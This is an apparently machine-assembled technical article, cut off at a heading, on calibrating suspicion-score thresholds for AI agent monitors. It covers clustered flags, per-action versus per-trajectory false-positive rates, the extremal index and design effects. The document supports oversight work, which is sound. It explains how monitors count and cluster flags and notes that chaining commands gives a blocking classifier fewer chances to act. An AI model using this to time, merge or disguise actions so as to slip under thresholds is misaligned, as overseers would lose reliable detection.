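# Correlated actions in AI agent trajectories and the calibration of monitor thresholds

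## What is being calibrated, and what counts as one observation?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a shell or an email client. The surrounding software adds the tool's output to the record before the next step. Agents can work for a long time with nobody watching, so developers often add a monitor, which is a second system (usually another language model) that gives each action a suspicion score. The monitor flags any action that scores above a chosen threshold, and a person audits it. A task is the assignment the agent attempts, and a trajectory is the full sequence of actions in one episode.

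To choose the threshold, a team runs the monitor over records of harmless behaviour and looks for a score that only a small share of those actions exceed. The actions are seldom independent, because actions in one trajectory resemble each other, as do trajectories that attempt the same task. The simplest method ignores this and treats each action as a separate observation, but 20,000 such scores can hold much less information than 20,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, because the second interview adds less information than the first.

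### From a score to an audit

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe each monitor by the part of the trajectory it sees, the points at which it scores, and the function that produces the score. Their baseline monitor sees only the agent's current message, while others reread the whole record at every message. Scores run from 1 to 10, and each is the mean of several samples from the monitor. The threshold depends on how many false positives human reviewers can examine.

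Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scores each proposed action from 0 to 100. The hand-labelled set of 125 actions includes harmless ones that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages with "rm -rf node_modules" or reading a template file called ".env.example". These actions matter more to a threshold than ordinary ones do because they make up the highest benign scores. Whether an action is benign is also partly a judgement. Of three reviewers, all simulated with a language model, the cautious one marked 45 of the 125 actions as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87.

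The audit budget, which is the number of flagged items that reviewers can examine in a given period, usually determines the target false-positive rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a false-positive rate of 0.01 produces one expected false alarm in 100 benign actions and 10,000 in a million. A team that can read only 1,000 false alarms per million benign actions needs a rate of 0.001. Correlation between actions doesn't change these expected counts, but it affects how the false alarms cluster and how well the team knows the rate.

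"False-positive rate" can refer to two different rates. The per-action rate is the share of benign actions that the monitor flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a per-action rate of 0.4% for a classifier that blocks risky actions by a coding agent, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The per-trajectory rate is the share of benign trajectories with at least one flagged action. Pramod and colleagues cap this rate at 10%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, likewise count at most one false alarm per safe sequence, however many of its steps would have triggered the monitor.

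Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a per-session figure for the same product: about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block. Some of those blocks will have been correct, so 10% is not a false-positive rate. Even if every block had been a mistake, 0.4% of calls and 10% of sessions could both be accurate, because the relation between the two rates depends on how long sessions run and how the blocks cluster within them.

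Both rates have benign behaviour in the denominator, but the share of alarms that are false is a fraction of all alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors fell on safe trajectories. This share changes with the amount of harmful behaviour in the data even when the monitor and threshold stay the same, so a threshold chosen on benign records alone cannot control it.

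### The threshold as a quantile

The benign records on which a team chooses the threshold are the calibration set. Write S for the monitor's score on a benign action and u for the threshold. A target of 0.1% asks for the u at which

P(S > u) = 0.001,

and that u is, by definition, the 99.9th percentile of the benign scores. Nobody knows the true percentile, so the team estimates it from the calibration set.

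Suppose the set holds 500 benign trajectories of 40 actions each, 20,000 actions in all. The plain method sorts the 20,000 scores from highest to lowest and puts the threshold at the 21st. Twenty actions then exceed it, and 20 out of 20,000 is 0.1%. (This supposes that no scores tie. A monitor that gives whole numbers from 0 to 100 may put 12 actions above 80 and another 30 at exactly 80, in which case no threshold yields 20 flags, and it matters whether a score equal to the threshold counts as a flag.)

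"Calibration" has another, mostly unrelated meaning in machine learning. A score is calibrated as a probability if, for example, about 30% of the cases scored at 30% are positive. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts its monitor for a similar score, a number from 0 to 100 that the monitor may treat as the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) aims to calibrate an agent's confidence in its own work in this sense, and estimates that confidence from the whole trajectory instead of only the last action.

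A threshold does not require calibrated probabilities. If every score rises by ten points, the probabilities are all wrong, but a threshold set at the 99.9th percentile rises by ten points too, so the monitor flags the same actions. Calibrated probabilities also don't guarantee a usable threshold. If 1% of trajectories are harmful and the monitor gives every trajectory a score of 1%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but any threshold flags either everything or nothing. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) makes this point generally about systems that score an agent's steps, noting that calibrated probabilities guarantee nothing about the false-alarm rate. Its method also uses a quantile of scores on good behaviour, but with one number per trajectory, whereas the plain method has one per action. Setting a threshold by quantile therefore still requires deciding what counts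 as one observation, such as an action or a trajectory.

### Actions, trajectories and tasks

Agent records have three levels, with actions grouped into trajectories and trajectories grouped into tasks. In statistical terms, a trajectory is a cluster of actions and a task is a cluster of trajectories, where a cluster is any group of observations that may be correlated. Some sources of this correlation are in the agent's behaviour and others are in the monitor.

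The most general cause of correlation between actions is the shared context window, the text that a language model takes as input. An agent chooses its fortieth action after reading the first thirty-nine, so an early decision to work in a certain directory, or a mistaken belief about what is broken, affects the actions that follow. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compared consecutive actions in the trajectories of three programming agents and found that most actions followed up on the previous one in all three.

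Agents also repeat steps. In *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), the typical duplicates are reopening the same span of a file, rerunning a nearly identical search and checking a status that has not changed. *TRACE* (2026) reports that over-cautious monitors produce false positives mostly by mistaking security vocabulary, such as "webshell", for actual violations. An agent that maintains a malware scanner may open a file full of such words a dozen times. If the monitor wrongly flags the first opening, it will probably flag the other eleven for the same reason.

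Retry loops are the extreme case. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, and OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck after four of these in a row. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repeated steps in 44 of 134 tasks on one benchmark, 64 of 100 on another and 51 of 100 on a third, even though it counted a step as repeated only when the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Only 24 of those 159 runs succeeded. For a monitor that looks for harm, a failed run is still a benign run and belongs in the calibration set. A team that kept only its successful trajectories would discard most of the loops, and its records would look less correlated than the traffic the monitor will run on.

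Direct counts of how suspicion-score flags bunch within trajectories are hard to find, but *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports counts for a similar case, automatic triggers for clumsy tool use in 1,080 assisted trajectories. The trigger for repeated calls fired 164 times in 34 trajectories, an average of nearly five times in each. The one for "strategic fixation" fired 1,841 times in 570 trajectories, an average of just over three, while the trigger for functional cycles hardly bunched at all (48 times in 42). These triggers are designed to detect repetition and similar faults, so some bunching is built in, and a suspicion score might behave differently. Still, the counts suggest that an average of four flags per flagged trajectory would not be unusual.

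A monitor can add correlation of its own. If it rereads the full history at each step, the text it scores at step 40 differs from the text at step 39 by only one action and its result. Anything that looked suspicious at step 5 is still in that text, so the score may stay high through 35 harmless actions. Blocking can also add correlation, because after one false alarm the agent may try something similar and set off another. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and may try again, up to three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

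*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a monitor that checks the sensor-based predictions behind an agent's maintenance decisions, using NASA data on turbofan engines. Each prediction uses a window of 30 engine cycles, and consecutive windows share 29 of them. With a threshold calibrated window by window for a target of 5%, the monitor sent 14.0% of clean test windows to a human. The overlap is probably not the only cause, because the monitor compares each prediction with earlier ones that it accepted. After a rejection, that comparison becomes out of date and can cause further rejections. The result still shows that per-observation calibration can miss its target by a wide margin when each score depends on what happened to the previous one.

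Trajectories of the same task can score high for the same reason, because the task itself requires the actions that raise the score. An agent repairing file permissions on a server will need administrator commands, whichever model runs it and however often the team repeats the run. Ten trajectories of that task are therefore ten observations of one source of high scores. Software projects can have the same effect. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) uses a corpus in which 46% of the material comes from a single project, Django, and warns that calibration on the pooled data could look right on average while failing badly on the smaller projects.

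### When forty actions are one observation

Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. The probability that both exceed a threshold is then the product of their separate probabilities. An agent waiting for a software build to finish might run the same administrator command 40 times to check on it, and the monitor might score the action 71 each time. If one benign trajectory in a hundred is like this and every action in the others scores 12, a threshold of 70 produces 40 false positives from the waiting agent when we count actions, but only one when we count trajectories.

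Each action has a 0.01 probability of scoring above 70. If actions were independent, two from the same trajectory would both exceed 70 with probability 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.01, because every action in a trajectory has the same score. After the first action, the other 39 add nothing to what the team knows about benign behaviour, so the number of trajectories is a better measure of how much evidence there is. The number of actions is still the right count for a reviewer who must open 40 flags.

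Many modern calibration methods require only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. Observations are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The waiting agent's 40 scores are exchangeable because they are identical, even though they are completely dependent. Pooling two trajectories gives 80 scores that are not exchangeable. The scores in positions 1 and 2 always match because both come from the first trajectory. Swapping position 2 with position 42 puts a score from the second trajectory in position 2, so positions 1 and 2 then match only when the two trajectories are of the same kind, about 98% of the time. The swap therefore changes the joint distribution. The two trajectories are still exchangeable as whole units, provided the team drew them in the same way from the same traffic.

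Any guarantee depends on what counts as one observation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that calibrating each step separately, as if the steps were exchangeable, gives no guarantee for the trajectory. Using whole trajectories as the unit avoids this problem but still requires an assumption about how the calibration set relates to later traffic. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists ways this assumption can fail: someone picks the calibration cases by hand, the developer updates the agent afterwards, or an adversary chooses the new cases after seeing the old ones.

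If the 20,000 actions in the 500 trajectories were independent, the 20 above the threshold would almost all come from different trajectories. If flags instead cluster, with an average of four flagged actions in each flagged trajectory, those 20 actions come from five trajectories. One agent might have been stuck in a retry loop, another might have kept reopening a file of malware signatures, and three might have been on tasks that needed administrator commands. In both cases, the plain quantile gives the same threshold, and 0.1% of actions are above it.

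But if the team had happened not to record one of the five trajectories, about four of the 20 highest scores would have been missing, and the threshold would have had to drop past four more actions to flag 20 again. Recording one more trajectory like these would have raised the threshold by as much. How reliable is a 0.1% rate based on 20,000 actions, 20 flags and five trajectories?

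## How does a false-positive rate per action become a rate per trajectory?

The monitor flagged 5 of the 500 trajectories, a per-trajectory false-positive rate of 1%. If the same 20 flags had fallen in 20 different trajectories, that rate would have been 4%, but the per-action rate would still have been 0.1%. The per-action rate limits the per-trajectory rate but doesn't determine it, so a team needs one more number to convert between them.

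### The independent case and the limits

Take a trajectory of n actions, each of which the monitor flags with probability p. If the actions are independent, the probability that the monitor flags none of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one flag is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 40, this comes to 3.9%, or about 20 of the 500 trajectories.

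Under any other kind of dependence, the probability lies somewhere between p and np, which here means between 0.1% and 4%. It can't be lower than p, because a flag on the first action is already enough to make the trajectory a flagged one, and that happens with probability p. It can't be higher than np, because adding up the probabilities for the n actions counts every flagged trajectory at least once and some of them several times. The rate is at the lower limit when flags are all or nothing, as they were for the agent that ran one command 40 times while it waited for a build. It is at the upper limit when no trajectory ever has two flags. (If p varies from step to step, the limits are the largest of the step probabilities and their sum.)

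Independence gives a per-trajectory rate close to the upper limit because two independent flags seldom land in the same 40 actions when each action has a 0.1% chance of being flagged. A team that applies the independent formula to an agent whose flags cluster will overestimate the per-trajectory rate and set a stricter threshold than it needs, so the monitor will miss more harmful actions. For example, a team that accepts flags on 1% of benign trajectories would calculate that it can flag at most 0.025% of their actions. If flagged trajectories average four flags each, it could flag 0.1% and stay within its limit.

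### The exact conversion

Let N be the number of flags in a trajectory, and let m be the average of N over the flagged trajectories only. Trajectories without flags add nothing to the total, so the average number of flags over all trajectories is the share of trajectories that have a flag, multiplied by m:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × m.

The left-hand side is np, because expected counts add up whether or not the actions are independent. Dividing by m gives

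P(N ≥ 1) = np / m.

In the running example, np is 0.04 flags per trajectory and m is 4, so the per-trajectory rate is np/m, or 1%. This relation is exact, however the flags depend on each other. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, derive the same relation for a long series of measurements cut into blocks of equal length. They assume that every measurement has the same distribution, but for trajectories p only needs to be the average over all the steps.

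A high per-action rate can make m large even when flags are independent. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works in two stages. The first, a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, flags 8.5% of benign calls, and a slower second stage reviews those calls and brings the rate down to 0.4%. In a session of 40 calls, the first stage would produce 3.4 flags on average. The average among flagged sessions must be at least that high, because leaving out sessions with no flags can only raise it, and with independent flags it would be 3.5. At a per-action rate of 0.1%, independent flags would average only 1.02 per flagged trajectory, so an average of four at that rate does point to clustering.

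The value of m also depends on the threshold, so a team that changes its threshold has to measure m again. Lowering the threshold adds flags to trajectories that already had some, which raises m, but it also brings in trajectories with a single flag, which lowers m.

### The extremal index

Hydrologists and insurers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. High river levels tend to cluster after a storm, so the number of high readings is a poor estimate of the number of floods. Statisticians summarise this clustering with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. In the limit of high thresholds, 1/θ is the mean number of exceedances that occur together. If they come four at a time, θ is 0.25.

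Write F(u) for the probability that a single score is at or below the threshold u. The highest of n independent scores stays at or below u with probability F(u)^n. For a series with extremal index θ, the corresponding approximation is

P(maximum ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ).

With F(u) = 0.999, n = 40 and θ = 0.25, the exponent is 10 and the probability that a trajectory has no flag is 0.990. About 1.0% of trajectories therefore have a flag, which agrees with the identity. *Modelling Time Series Extremes* (Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, 2012) describes the maximum as effectively that of nθ independent observations. Here, the maximum over forty actions behaves like the maximum over ten independent ones, but that doesn't make the forty actions equivalent to ten independent observations for estimating the per-action rate.

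The formal definition of the extremal index θ lets the series length n and the threshold u increase together so that the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − F(u)), approaches a constant τ. The series has extremal index θ if the probability of no exceedance then tends to e^(−τθ). Chavez-Demoulin and Davison give the example of an event that occurs on average once a century. If such events are independent, the probability of a century without one is 0.368. If θ is 0.1, the event still occurs ten times in an average millennium, but the occurrences tend to cluster, and the probability of a century without one is about 0.9.

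Correlation between scores doesn't determine θ. Consider a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus random noise. With normal noise, θ is 1, meaning that extremes stop clustering as the threshold rises toward its limit. With Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous values, θ is 0.2 and extremes come in groups of five on average, because an enormous value takes several steps to fade below the threshold. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison note that the normal series can still clump at lower thresholds. The 99.9th percentile of a monitor's scores may well be one of these, so the observed m at the team's own threshold is a safer guide than a theoretical θ.

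### Estimating θ from flags

The simplest estimate treats each trajectory as a block and divides the number of flagged trajectories by the number of flags. *Empirical central limit theorem for cluster functionals without mixing* (2015) gives the general form of this blocks estimator, which is the number of blocks with an exceedance divided by the number of exceedances. For the running example, the estimate is 5/20 = 0.25, the same as 1/m.

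The runs estimator groups flags by the gaps between them instead of by blocks. Two flags belong to different clusters if at least r consecutive unflagged actions separate them, and the estimate is the number of clusters divided by the number of flags. Suppose the monitor flags actions 5, 6, 9 and 30 of a trajectory. With r = 5, the first three flags form one cluster and the last forms another, so the estimate is 2/4 = 0.5. With r = 25, all four flags form one cluster and the estimate is 1/4 = 0.25. If every flagged trajectory looked like this one, a team that chose r = 5 would predict a per-trajectory rate of 2% when the true rate was 1%, because it would count two clusters in each flagged trajectory.

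Chavez-Demoulin and Davison prefer the runs estimator to the blocks estimator, citing computations in which it had lower bias. But they study continuous records such as river flows, where block edges are arbitrary and may split a flood in two. A trajectory has a real beginning and end, and the per-trajectory rate depends on the same count that the blocks estimator uses.

Ferro and Segers's intervals estimator (2003) avoids choosing r by using the times between exceedances. Rescale those times so that they average 1. In the limit, the next exceedance comes almost at once with probability 1 − θ, because it belongs to the same cluster. With probability θ, the cluster is over, and the wait for the next exceedance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. The mean of the squared waiting time is then θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ, so θ equals twice the squared mean divided by the mean square. Markovich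 and Rodionov (2020), in *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation*, give the version for real data. If T₁ to T_L are the L gaps between successive exceedances and the longest gap is more than two steps, the estimate is

2 (Σ(Tᵢ − 1))² / (L Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)),

or 1 if this comes out above 1.

The method suits one long record but works badly on 500 short ones. If a team joins its trajectories end to end, the gaps between flagged trajectories depend on the order of the files. For five trajectories with four consecutive flags each, the estimate is 0.42 if they are evenly spaced in the joined record, but 0.22 if the gaps between them are 500, 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 actions. Running the estimator on each trajectory separately is no better, because 495 of the 500 have no flags. The code that Ferro and Coelho (2005) wrote for the estimator returns a default value of 1 when a series has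 fewer than two extreme values, so an average over all the trajectories would be close to 1 and wrongly suggest that the flags don't cluster.

Statisticians also have difficulty choosing the threshold. *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index* (2011) argues that any particular estimate is hard to justify without an objective way of choosing the threshold. A monitoring team has less trouble because its target rate already determines the threshold at which it needs to know m, but it may still have too few flags. Markovich and Rodionov describe one test for choosing the threshold that works satisfactorily with at least 80 exceedances, and the running example has 20.

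### Where short trajectories strain the theory

A team that only wants the per-trajectory rate on its own records can count flagged trajectories and doesn't need the extremal index θ. The index is useful for predicting the rate at other trajectory lengths, but those predictions depend on its assumptions. The theory assumes a long, stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour is the same at every point. It also assumes that extremes far apart in the series are almost independent, and that the series does not stay above a high threshold for too long.

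Agent trajectories can break all of these conditions. A mistaken belief formed at action 5 may still be in the agent's context at action 40, so even distant actions may not be close to independent. The agent waiting for a build stays above the threshold for its whole trajectory. Doubling the trajectory's length would double the cluster's size, so no fixed θ could describe both lengths.

The false-positive rate per action can also change between phases of a trajectory. An agent repairing a program might read files for 30 actions and then run commands for ten. Suppose the monitor never flags a file read but flags each command with probability 0.4%. The average over the 40 actions is 0.1%, and if the flags are independent, the per-trajectory rate is still 3.9%. But a trajectory that ends after the 30 reads has no chance of a flag, whereas the formula for independent actions at 0.1% gives it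 a 3% chance. Schirmer and colleagues list a related weakness of their monitor, which applies one threshold at every step even though scores may depend systematically on the step. The thesis *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events* points out that several existing estimation methods for θ can't include covariates, so they can't adjust for the phase or the kind of task.

The approximation can be inaccurate for a short series, even one that meets the conditions. Buriticá and colleagues use an example in which each value is the largest of three consecutive random draws, much as if a monitor scored each action by the worst thing in a three-step window. One extreme draw raises three values in a row, so θ is 1/3. For 40 values and a per-action rate of 0.1%, the approximation gives a per-trajectory rate of 1.33%, while the exact rate is 1.39%. The difference comes from draws near the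 two ends, which raise only one or two values. For ten values, the approximation gives 0.33% and the exact rate is 0.40%, so the error grows from about 5% of the exact rate to 17%.

Whole-number scores cause a more basic problem. The theory defines θ as a limit as the threshold rises towards the top of the score range, and Buriticá and colleagues exclude distributions that give the maximum score a positive probability. If a monitor gives some benign actions 100 out of 100, that limit doesn't apply to it, although the identity with m still does.

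### Trajectories of different lengths

Suppose half of the 500 trajectories have 10 actions and the other half have 70, which keeps the average at 40. If flags are independent at 0.1% per action, 1.0% of the short trajectories and 6.8% of the long ones have at least one flag. The overall rate is still 3.9%, but about seven in eight of the flagged trajectories are long. This rate therefore describes neither group, and it will change if users start giving the agent longer tasks.

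The identity holds for trajectories of unequal length if n is the average length and p is the total number of flags divided by the total number of actions. It can't be used to predict how the rate will change with length, because that depends on what causes the clustering. The table gives per-trajectory rates under three patterns, all with 0.1% of actions flagged.

| Actions per trajectory | Independent flags | Clusters with θ = 0.25 | A flag on every tenth action of one trajectory in 100 |
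|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 70 | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 400 | 33% | 9.5% | 1% |

In the θ = 0.25 column, clusters start and end within a trajectory, as when an agent retries a command several times and moves on, so a longer trajectory can contain more clusters. In the last column, the cause is a property of the whole trajectory, such as a task that needs administrator commands throughout, so extra length only adds flags to trajectories that already had some. At 40 actions, the two patterns have the same per-action rate, m and per-trajectory rate. At 400 actions, the monitor flags almost ten times as many trajectories under the first pattern as under the second. A team with only 40-action records therefore has reason to be wary of predicting the per-trajectory rate for much longer runs.

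### Pooled and averaged rates

When trajectories differ in length, "the per-action rate" can mean either a pooled rate or an averaged rate. The pooled rate is the total number of flags divided by the total number of actions. The averaged rate is the mean, across trajectories, of the share of actions flagged in each, so a trajectory of 10 actions counts as much as one of 70.

Suppose again that 250 trajectories have 10 actions each and 250 have 70, and that five trajectories have four flags each. The pooled rate is 20/20,000 = 0.1% whether those five are long or short. If all five are long, each has 4/70 of its actions flagged, and the averaged rate is 0.057%. If all five are short, each has 4/10 flagged, and the averaged rate is 0.4%. The per-trajectory rate is 5/500 = 1% in both cases.

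The pooled rate matters to a reviewer who opens every flag, because each flag takes time regardless of its trajectory's length. The averaged rate is the probability of a flag on an action picked at random from a randomly picked trajectory. Confusing the two can move the threshold a long way. Suppose all the flags, including any new ones, are in long trajectories. If the team lowers the threshold until the averaged rate reaches 0.1%, it will have 35 flags instead of the 20 it planned for.

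### Halting the agent at the first flag

So far the agent has carried on after a flag. If the software halts it at the first flag instead, the per-trajectory rate doesn't change, because nothing before that flag is different. But each flagged trajectory now has exactly one flag, so m is 1, and the 20 flags in the running example become five.

The per-action rate in the deployment records also falls. If the first flag comes at action 20 on average, halting removes the last 20 actions of five trajectories, leaving 5 flags in 19,900 actions, or 0.025%. This lower rate doesn't mean that a team has room to lower the threshold. If it did so until 0.1% of deployed actions were flagged again, it would halt about 4% of benign trajectories, four times as many as before.

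When Anthropic designed auto mode, it concluded that ending a session at every false positive would be a serious usability problem for long tasks, even at a rate of 0.4%. Claude Code therefore blocks the action and lets the agent continue. Further blocks on similar attempts would raise m, but Anthropic says that a false positive leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way, which would keep m fairly close to 1.

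### What published rates imply for a session

Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate is per benign tool call, and the company gives no rate per session. At 40 calls per session, anywhere from 0.4% to 16% of sessions could have false blocks. The share would be 14.8% if the blocks were independent, and 4% if affected sessions averaged four blocks each. If most false positives really do lead to only one retry, the true figure is probably in the upper part of the range. For unattended runs of 40 calls, the minimum is 0.8%, because Claude Code terminates a run after 20 blocks.

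These figures depend on what counts as a call. File reads, searches and edits inside the project directory skip the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its sample of 10,000 calls includes them. If only 10 of a session's 40 calls reach the classifier and the 0.4% rate was measured on such calls, the upper limit is 4% of sessions instead of 16%. Anthropic also treats a chain of shell commands as one action, so an agent that joins its commands together gives the classifier fewer chances to block it. The classifier also checks calls by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts, so these add to the session's total number of checked calls.

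Anthropic also reported that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block, which allows a rough check. If every block were a false positive and the rate were 0.4% per call, sessions would average 25 classified calls if affected sessions had one block each, or 100 calls if they had four. Both are plausible lengths for a coding session. The check can't narrow the range much further, because some of the blocks were presumably correct and the customer's work may differ from that of Anthropic's employees.

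*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A second agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works. According to OpenAI, most actions need no review, and the reviewer approves around 99% of those that do. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a third-party guide to configuring Codex, attributes more exact figures to OpenAI, with approval for 99.1% of reviewed actions and 99.93% of all actions. The remainder includes correct refusals, so these figures don't directly give a false-positive rate. For sessions of 40 actions, the 0.07% refusal rate across all actions implies that at most 2.8% of sessions contain a refusal. Using the 0.9% rate for reviewed actions instead would wrongly raise that limit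 to 36%.

Some papers report the rate per run instead. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result in which formal monitors, which check recorded traces against explicit rules, fired on 29.3% of benign runs. This can't be compared with the per-call rate of 0.4% without knowing the length of the runs and the number of flags in each flagged run. A monitor that flagged 0.4% of calls independently would also flag about 29% of runs if each run had 87 calls.

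## How many independent observations are correlated actions worth?

The 0.1% rate in the running example is an estimate. Another 500 trajectories from the same traffic would give a slightly different share of high scores, and the size of the difference depends on how much information 20,000 correlated actions hold. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers that label several texts by the same person, and defines the design effect as the variance of an estimate under the actual clustered design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate.

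### The variance of a mean over trajectories

Suppose a monitor scores k trajectories of n actions each. Each action has a value, which is either its score or an indicator equal to 1 if the score exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. Each value has variance σ². The values of two actions from the same trajectory have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation, and values from different trajectories are independent.

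The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One trajectory has n variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so the variance of its total is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The k totals are independent, so their variances add up. The mean is the grand total divided by kn, which divides the variance by (kn)²:

Var(mean) = (σ²/kn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

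If the actions were independent, the variance would be σ²/kn, so the factor in brackets is the design effect. With n = 40 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 20,000 actions are worth about 4,080 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.1 has such a large effect because every action shares it with 39 others, and it matters less in smaller clusters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety benchmarks that generate many prompts from one template. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. The design effect is 1 if ρ is 0 and rises to n if ρ is 1, when each trajectory counts as a single observation. Kaur similarly counts an adaptive attack on a model as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last.

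Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4.9 makes them 2.2 times as large. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 actions score above 50. If the actions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 4.7% to 5.3%. With the design effect, it runs from 4.3% to 5.7%.

### Why longer trajectories stop helping

The effective sample size of k trajectories is kn / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which approaches a ceiling of k/ρ as n grows. For 500 trajectories and ρ = 0.1 the ceiling is 5,000, so the team already has about four-fifths of the information that 500 trajectories could provide. More actions per trajectory would make the estimate of each trajectory's average more precise, but the 500 averages would still differ from one another.

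Adding trajectories does help: 1,000 trajectories of 40 actions are worth about 8,160 independent actions, twice as many as 500 trajectories. Shorter trajectories help too. 20,000 actions are worth about 10,500 independent ones when they come from 2,000 trajectories of ten, compared with about 4,080 when they come from 500 trajectories of 40. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for repeated trials of benchmark questions. In their example, results vary much more between questions than between trials of the same question, and 400 trials spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 trials spread over ten.

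*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model answers each question several times, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers to one question is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. The answers to one question are therefore never worth more than three independent ones, however many times the model answers it.

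### Trajectories of unequal length

If trajectory i has nᵢ actions and there are N actions in all, the same sum gives a design effect of

1 + (Σnᵢ²/N − 1)ρ.

Σnᵢ²/N replaces the average length. It is the average length of the trajectory that a randomly chosen action belongs to, so long trajectories count for more because they contain more of the actions. With 250 trajectories of 10 actions and 250 of 70, the ordinary average is still 40, but the weighted average is 62.5. The design effect rises from 4.9 to 7.15, and the 20,000 actions are worth about 2,800 independent observations.

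One very long trajectory can reduce the effective sample size even more. Suppose the team adds a single trajectory of 2,000 actions to its 500 trajectories of 40, perhaps from an agent stuck in a loop overnight. The set now has 22,000 actions, but the design effect is 22.7 and the effective sample size falls from 4,080 to about 970. It falls because the plain average gives one trajectory 9% of the weight, so its peculiarities affect the result far too much, even though the records contain no less information than before. Weighting each trajectory's average by nᵢ / [1 + (nᵢ − 1)ρ] would bring the effective sample size back to about 4,090. However, the weighted average no longer estimates the pooled rate if long trajectories have a different rate from short ones.

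### Correlation that fades with distance

So far we have assumed that every pair of actions in a trajectory has the same correlation, so actions 1 and 40 are as strongly correlated as actions 1 and 2. That fits a cause that lasts for the whole trajectory, but not a retry loop that the agent soon exits.

Let ρⱼ be the correlation between two actions that are j steps apart. A trajectory has n − j such pairs, and adding up the covariances as before gives a design effect of

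1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) ρⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to n − 1. If every ρⱼ equals ρ, this is 1 + (n − 1)ρ again.

The standard model of fading correlation is the first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed coefficient times the previous value plus fresh noise. With a coefficient of 0.8, the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours, 0.33 at five steps and about 0.01 at twenty. The design effect approaches (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 as trajectories get longer. For 40 actions it is 8.0, because actions near the ends have fewer neighbours, so 40 actions are worth five independent observations. The table shows how many independent observations 500 trajectories are worth under each kind of correlation.

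| Actions per trajectory | Same correlation of 0.1 for every pair | Autoregression with coefficient 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,630 | 920 |
| 40 | 4,080 | 2,500 |
| 400 | 4,890 | 22,500 |
| 4,000 | 4,990 | 222,500 |

Fading correlation is more costly in short trajectories, but it has no ceiling, because about every ninth further action adds one independent observation.

A single intraclass correlation doesn't show whether correlation is constant or fades with the distance between actions. The autoregressive correlations average 0.18 over all pairs in a 40-action trajectory. A team that measured 0.18 and assumed it was constant would get the design effect right at 40 actions, but it would predict that 500 trajectories of 400 actions were worth about 2,750 independent observations when they were worth 22,500. The team can distinguish the two patterns by calculating the correlation separately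 for each distance. It should measure deviations from the average over all trajectories, because subtracting each trajectory's own average would remove the effect of any cause that persists throughout it.

Real agents probably show both patterns. Suppose the correlation has the same short-range carry-over but falls to 0.1 instead of zero, so that ρⱼ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ʲ. Then 500 trajectories of 40 actions are worth about 1,790 independent actions, and 500 trajectories of 400 actions are worth about 4,170. The ceiling is again 5,000, because only the persistent part of the correlation affects it.

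### Estimating the intraclass correlation

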